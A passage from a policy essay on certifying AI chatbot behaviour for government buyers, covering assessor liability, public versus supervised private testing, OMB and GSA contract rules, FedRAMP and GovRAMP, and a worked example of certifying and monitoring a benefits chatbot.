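The PIP litigation shows how slow and uncertain this remedy can be. In 2013 a French court ordered TÜV to pay millions of euros, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2015, and hundreds of women had to return their damages. German courts dismissed a patient's claim before one of them referred questions to the EU's highest court, according to the law firm CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). The EU court left liability to national courts, whose rules differ, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). In May 2021, more than a decade after the implants left the market, the Paris Court of Appeal cleared TÜV of liability towards many of the claimants,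 according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

Assessors can still be liable for more than they expect. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that one French court found the certifier had duties to both patients and distributors. The court did not accept the manufacturer's fraud as a full excuse, because a thorough inspection could have discovered it. An AI assessor facing such claims would need expensive insurance and might decline difficult work or write a very narrow certificate. A limit on damages would reduce this risk but leave some victims without full compensation.

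**Loss of accreditation** threatens an assessor's whole business, not just one fee. This deters bad assessments only if someone detects them and is willing to act. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it rarely had reliable evidence against them. In a field with few assessors, removing one could leave dozens of providers without anyone to renew their certificates. The scheme therefore needs a rule for certificates already issued by a removed assessor, such as keeping them valid for three months while another assessor rechecks the riskiest systems.

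I would not rely on any single remedy here.

### Government testers or supervised firms

Governments could do the testing themselves, as some bills in Congress propose. This would remove the commercial tie between assessor and developer. A law could also give government testers access that a private firm would have to negotiate, and they could compare results from competing developers without passing secrets between clients. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists proposals for another option, a single independent or semi-independent testing organisation.

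But governments often lack the staff. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. New York City has had trouble with a much smaller job, enforcing its hiring law. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

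A government may have good reasons to keep tests for biological weapons confidential, but it could also cite security to hide an embarrassing result. The White House has not published its testing framework, so outsiders already cannot judge its tests.

A government testing body can face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a report that delays a popular product, and it could also use testing to punish a company it dislikes. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, describes in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) how Gujarat's emphasis on economic growth encouraged polluting industries to expand too fast for the state's regulator to keep up. FedRAMP's reviewers also felt similar pressure when they approved Microsoft's GCC High, which several agencies already used. A testing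 body with a fixed budget and a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss would be better protected, but it would still depend on the government for money.

Under supervised private assessment, private firms provide most of the specialists, while a public body assigns them, controls their fees and rechecks a sample of their work. A 2002 US law created a non-profit organisation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the main conflict of interest remains. The Gujarat experiment went further and is the best evidence for a supervised market. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put its benefits at $7,300, although both figures depend on strong assumptions.

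Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015, and J-PAL reports that software now makes the assignments so that officials cannot influence them. But according to 3ie, the regulator had still not introduced independent rechecks at the plants by 2019. Without rechecks, an auditor can accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. Two other Indian states considered similar schemes but made no changes.

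For most commercial AI systems, supervised private assessment is the better choice because a small public team can recheck a sample of certificates more easily than test every product. The scheme should collect the money for those rechecks before it issues its first certificate, and should publish the number of rechecks each year. Government testers are better suited to assessing dangers when the work requires classified knowledge, such as help with biological weapons, because few private assessors could see the material they need.

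## How could a public buyer use a certificate of AI behaviour?

No American scheme yet assigns and pays AI assessors the way Gujarat does for its factories. A public buyer can still require an independent assessment in its contract. US federal agencies already have to ask AI vendors for a lot of information, but nearly all of it comes from the vendors themselves.

### What federal agencies must ask for

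In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. Both replaced the previous administration's versions, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2026). In December 2025 OMB's director issued a third, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which requires agencies to write two principles into every new contract for a large language model. The first is truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, and the second is ideological neutrality. This memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

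An agency that invites offers for a language model must request four things: the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that breach the principles. A card typically summarises how the developer trained the model, which risks it found and how the model scored on tests. The agency may also ask for the vendor's own tests of bias and accuracy, in several languages if needed. Vought says that public-facing models may need more documents. He does not require anyone outside the vendor to check the documents.

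The provider of the benefits chatbot rents its model, so it could describe its own instructions and filters but would depend on the developer for other information about the system. The memorandum accepts that a reseller's information may be limited. It also advises agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. An agency could also make the loss of a certificate grounds for ending the contract.

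Since 19 October 2026, GSA, which runs FedRAMP, has gone further in its own contracts by requiring its staff to include a new clause when they buy language models. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data.

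*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describe the main terms, which fall into two groups.

| Term in GSA's clause | Subject | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and support firms see government data only as far as the contract requires | Security | Contractor |
| The contractor permanently deletes government data at the end, including model weights and indexes derived from it | Security | Contractor, which documents the deletion |
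| Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty | Behaviour | Contractor |
| Notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful | Behaviour | Contractor |
| Reasonable efforts to give access to a replacement model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Behaviour | Contractor gives access, agency tests |
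| A right to run automated tests, including on the system as deployed | Behaviour | Agency |
| A right to suspend use at any time | Both | Agency |

The security terms specify how the contractor must handle the data. The behavioural terms set no error rate, and they allow, but do not require, the government to test a model. An agency with no testers of its own cannot use this right, and Zava notes that an evaluation window is of no use to a buyer without its own test suite. An outside assessor could supply the test questions and the people to judge the answers.

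Some of the criteria would need clearer definitions first. The clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that different people could read it very differently. The benefits agency's definition of harmful advice leaves assessors much less room to disagree.

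### FedRAMP's priority route for chatbots

Many federal workers already use chatbots that have gone through a priority route for certification, but the route has little to do with the quality of the answers. On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' heads of IT, urgently asked FedRAMP to put conversational AI for everyday office use at the front of its queue. FedRAMP (2025) opened the route six days later. A service has to meet all five criteria:

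- It has features that large organisations expect: a single login, automatic management of user accounts, access by role, and live usage figures.
- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the largest agencies want it, or the Council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term government contracts.
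- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorisation within two months.

The first service on the list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. A company could meet every criterion with a chatbot that regularly invents legal deadlines, because the criteria don't test whether its answers are accurate. That is reasonable for a security programme, and when GSA announced the route it openly promised a faster view of companies' "security posture". But GSA also used the phrase "trusted AI tools" in the same announcement, and a benefits manager could easily take that to mean that the tools' answers can be trusted.

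FedRAMP's 2024 draft plan for generative AI would have evaluated services' performance on benchmarks chosen in advance. The final version replaced the benchmarks with model cards that set out each service's intended uses and limitations, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). GSA attributed the change to customer feedback and reported more than 200 comments in under two months, but did not explain the commenters' objections to benchmarks.

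The change had some merit. A general benchmark would have given the benefits agency little information about eligibility advice, and developers could have trained their models on a published set of questions. A card with a warning against using the model for legal advice might have been more useful. But the developer writes the card, so FedRAMP had replaced a crude measurement with a company's description of its own product. The choice mattered little at the time because the plan only decided which services, initially up to 12, would start the security review early, and each still had to complete the normal review.

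### GovRAMP and the states

GovRAMP runs a programme similar to FedRAMP for state and local governments. According to GovRAMP's *AI Security Task Force*, about a hundred members from governments and companies are working out how to handle AI inside cloud products. They chose to build on NIST's existing security controls and AI risk framework instead of writing a new framework.

The task force has produced a guide to the questions buyers should ask and a form for providers to report their AI functions, governance and known risks. For 2026, it planned to require providers to give notice when they add generative AI to a certified product, and to mark AI products on GovRAMP's public lists. It also planned to draft guidance on procurement and on who is responsible for what, and to work throughout the year on overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of controls to a particular technology.

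If a state bought an ordinary case-management system and a chatbot was later added to it, the notices and labels would at least show the state that it had something new to examine. But the form still relies on self-reporting, and the plan doesn't include a test of outputs.

### Assessing once and reusing the result

The economic argument for FedRAMP is that many agencies can share one examination. The same argument applies to AI when the agencies share what is being examined. If 20 agencies use the same meeting summariser with the same settings, one assessor can test how it handles permissions, whether an outsider can extract data, and how often its summaries include decisions that nobody made. Even then, the results may not apply equally to a court and a weather service, because their meetings differ.

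A benefits chatbot differs from one agency to the next because each agency adds its own instructions, connects its own rulebook and serves its own claimants. Suppose ten states buy the chatbot for a food benefit whose main rules are federal but whose income limits vary by state. A test in Ohio would show how well the chatbot applies the federal rules with Ohio's instructions, but it would not reveal that Nevada had uploaded last year's limits.

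A certificate could have two parts, with the provider obtaining a base certificate for the product and each agency adding a supplement for its own deployment. FedRAMP already separates the cloud service from the agency's use of it in a similar way. OMB's memorandum makes a similar distinction, since agencies may ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose the instructions, filters and further training the vendor has added.

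| | Base certificate | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Named model and version, standard instructions, filters, logging | Local instructions, rulebook, connected data and users |
| Typical claim | A skilled attacker rarely obtains another person's data | Harmful advice to this agency's claimants stays below a limit |
| Who commissions it | The provider, which spreads the cost over its customers | The agency, with the provider's help |
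| Needs review when | The product changes | The product or the local set-up changes |

Ten separate full tests, at about 1,500 hours of expert reading each, would take about 15,000 hours. One full test of a standard version, followed by ten local tests of 2,995 conversations each, would take only about 3,000 hours.

However, the states would get less for their money. With no failures, 2,995 conversations support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The large sample behind the base certificate strengthens that claim only if the local version behaves like the standard one. The assessor can partly check this by asking both versions some of the base questions and comparing the answers. If Nevada's instructions leave the answers about federal rules unchanged, the base result is good evidence of how the local version handles those rules, and the experts can concentrate on Nevada's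 own rules.

Sharing a machine grader would save more reading, but the grader also needs a local check. A grader that uses Ohio's income limits would mark correct answers for Nevada as wrong and could pass answers that repeat Ohio's figures.

### The benefits chatbot, from claims to certificate

The benefits agency is planning for 200,000 conversations a year, a tenth of them in Spanish. Before inviting bids, it writes down what it wants to know and how much evidence it would need.

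| Claim | Limit | Result that would support it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful wrong advice in English | Below 1 in 10,000 conversations | No failures in 33,300 |
| Harmful wrong advice in Spanish | Below 1 in 1,000 conversations | No failures in about 3,330 |
| Needless referral to a caseworker | Below 10% of answerable questions | No more than 80 in 1,000 |
| Disclosure of another claimant's data | Below 10% of skilled attack campaigns | No success in 29 |

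The third claim guards against excessive caution. The Spanish limit is ten times weaker because the agency cannot afford the larger test, and it will have to defend that choice to the people affected.

The provider already holds a base certificate covering the model, the standard instructions, the filters and the attack campaigns. The campaigns support the last claim as long as the agency connects no new data. The supplement covers the agency's own instructions, its current rulebook and a list of benefits. It leaves out housing support, which the agency added too recently to have a record of enquiries.

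The scheme owner then picks an assessor at random from the accredited firms and pays it a fixed fee from a common fund. The firm earned its accreditation by finding planted faults in practice chatbots. It brings in two retired caseworkers from another agency, one of whom speaks Spanish.

The firm first checks the controls, confirming that only two named employees can change the instructions and that the deployed version matches the base certificate. It then puts questions drawn from the past two years' enquiries to the system and has a language model grade the answers. The caseworkers read every answer the grader flags. They also mix 29 known harmful answers in each language into the set it grades.

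Suppose the grader finds all 29 in English and the chatbot gives no harmful advice in 33,300 English conversations. In Spanish, the grader finds only 24 of the 29. If the grader then finds no harmful advice in the chatbot's Spanish conversations, that result is weak evidence of safety, because the grader may have missed some.

A certifier who took no part in the tests reviews the evidence, certifies the chatbot for English and records the Spanish claim as unresolved. The provider can still settle that claim without a better grader by having the Spanish-speaking caseworker read 2,995 answers, which would take her about 150 hours. The public register shows the certificate, its limits and the unresolved claim.

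### Authorisation, monitoring and suspension

The agency's official must now decide whether to use the chatbot. At the certified limit, 180,000 English conversations a year would include 18 pieces of harmful advice. He compares that with the agency's telephone line, where nobody has ever counted the errors. He authorises the chatbot for English, provided that every reply about eligibility shows how to reach a caseworker and that the agency accepts late claims from people whom the chatbot misled. Spanish speakers go straight to a caseworker for now, which protects them from an untested system but may make them wait longer.

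After the launch, software compares the instructions, filters and rulebook with the certified files, and experts read 500 random conversations a week. The agency needs to decide in advance what they must find before it acts. A sensible rule is to investigate every harmful answer and suspend the certificate after two in the same week. If one were enough for suspension, a chatbot exactly at the limit would have a 93% chance of losing its certificate within a year, compared with about 6% if two in the same week were needed. Requiring two would still catch a serious fault quickly, since a chatbot that misled one claimant in 100 would have a 96% chance of producing at least two harmful answers in the first week's sample.

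In May the provider edits the instructions to make replies shorter and reports the edit as a change of tone. The chatbot starts to leave out the exception for disabled claimants. That week the experts find four harmful answers.

The certifier suspends the certificate and records the suspension in the register, where other agencies with the same base certificate can see the warning. Separately, the official restores the earlier instructions, which the assessor had tested, and turns off answers about disability until someone has checked them. If he bought the chatbot through GSA, the clause also lets him suspend it altogether. Any other buyer could copy that clause.

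The chatbot has held about 3,500 English conversations since the edit. If one in 100 went wrong, the agency needs to contact about 35 people. Caseworkers search the records for anyone who mentioned a disability and call them. According to Zava, GSA's clause requires, for AI agents, a summary of the recorded steps and the sources consulted, where the system keeps such records. The benefits agency should ask for the same from its chatbot, because it would show whether a wrong answer came from the rulebook or from how the model used it. The certificate is restored once the new instructions pass a fresh test that includes new questions about disability.

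The timetable is tighter when the model is due to be replaced. Zava reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. GSA's 30-day window contains about 21 working days, so about ten experts would have to work full time to read all the answers, which takes 1,500 hours. One expert could read just the answers that differ between the old and new models, which might take 75 hours. But the contractor only has to make reasonable efforts to provide the window. Where another company controls the retirement, as it would here, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to obtain access.

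Much of this procedure already exists in cloud certification.

| Step | What cloud certification already has | What behaviour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Lists of controls and security outcomes | Definitions of harm, with a limit for each |
| Scope | A description of the service and its parts | Local instructions, rulebook, languages and users |
| Assessor | Accreditation and practical examinations | Proof that the firm can recognise wrong answers |
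| Tests | Checks of settings, penetration testing | Representative conversations and tested graders |
| Certification decision | Review of evidence, public listing | Rules for unresolved claims |
| Authorisation | An official who accepts the risk | A judgement about tolerable error rates |
| Monitoring | Automated checks, notices of change | Experts who read real conversations |
| Suspension | Repair of known weaknesses, review of the risk | Error counts that trigger action, and a tested version to return to |

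The items in the right-hand column account for most of the expense. Randomly assigning assessors would be new to both fields, but it is an administrative reform that needs no new science.

### Costs, small vendors and box-ticking

If benefits experts cost $80 an hour, 1,500 hours of reading answers costs $120,000. That is 1.2% of a $10 million contract and 24% of a $500,000 one. A requirement that looks neutral could therefore leave only large vendors in the market, and they would later have less reason to keep their prices down.

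Small firms already have a hard time selling AI to the government. FedRAMP's priority route favours companies that five large agencies already want. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals with technology companies, signed its first such contract only in October 2026. The contractors' association PSC (2026) warned GSA about disproportionate compliance burdens in the June draft of its clause and asked for a phased start. After GSA published the final text, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that it had improved but could still keep some technology companies out of the public market. Both groups speak for sellers, who would be expected to object, but testing does cost small firms more relative to their size, because the cost of a test depends on the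 claim and not on the size of the company.

Tiered requirements would solve part of the problem. A tool that drafts internal memos could need only the vendor's documents. A chatbot that gives out office addresses could need an outside test for an error rate below 1 in 100. That test takes 299 conversations without a failure, and reading them takes about 15 hours and costs $1,200. Only systems that can cause people to lose money, health or liberty would need the full procedure. The tier should depend on the harm and the number of people exposed to it, not on the contract price, since a cheap chatbot can mislead as many claimants as an expensive one. Vendors would be tempted to choose a low tier, so someone else has to choose it, but an agency in a hurry will be tempted too.

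Providers can avoid repeating work when one scheme accepts another's results, which is called mutual recognition. FedRAMP already lets providers use a SOC 2 report for its transitional Class A. A scheme for the benefits chatbot could accept a FedRAMP certificate as evidence about data security and AIUC-1's tests as evidence about hidden instructions. It should decide separately for each claim whether to accept another scheme's results, and never treat an AI certificate as proof of general safety.

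Box-ticking is hard to prevent. An agency can meet OMB's minimum by collecting four documents and filing them unread, and a busy official could do the same with a certificate. A certificate worded "no harmful advice in 33,300 English conversations; Spanish unresolved" can help a little because it is harder to misread than a badge. The agency also needs at least one employee who knows the claimants' usual problems and will try a few dozen of them on the chatbot before the official signs. That person might notice in an afternoon that nobody had tested questions about housing.

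Agencies could begin by giving credit for certificates when they compare bids. Vought already allows them to use vendors' disclosures in this way if the invitation to bid includes the relevant criteria. A small provider with a good narrow certificate could then beat a famous competitor that offers only a model card. Agencies would be unwise to require certificates for every purchase while so few firms can issue them, because a shortage of assessors would delay useful systems and push up fees. Starting with credit would also let agencies find out what certification costs before they require it of everyone.
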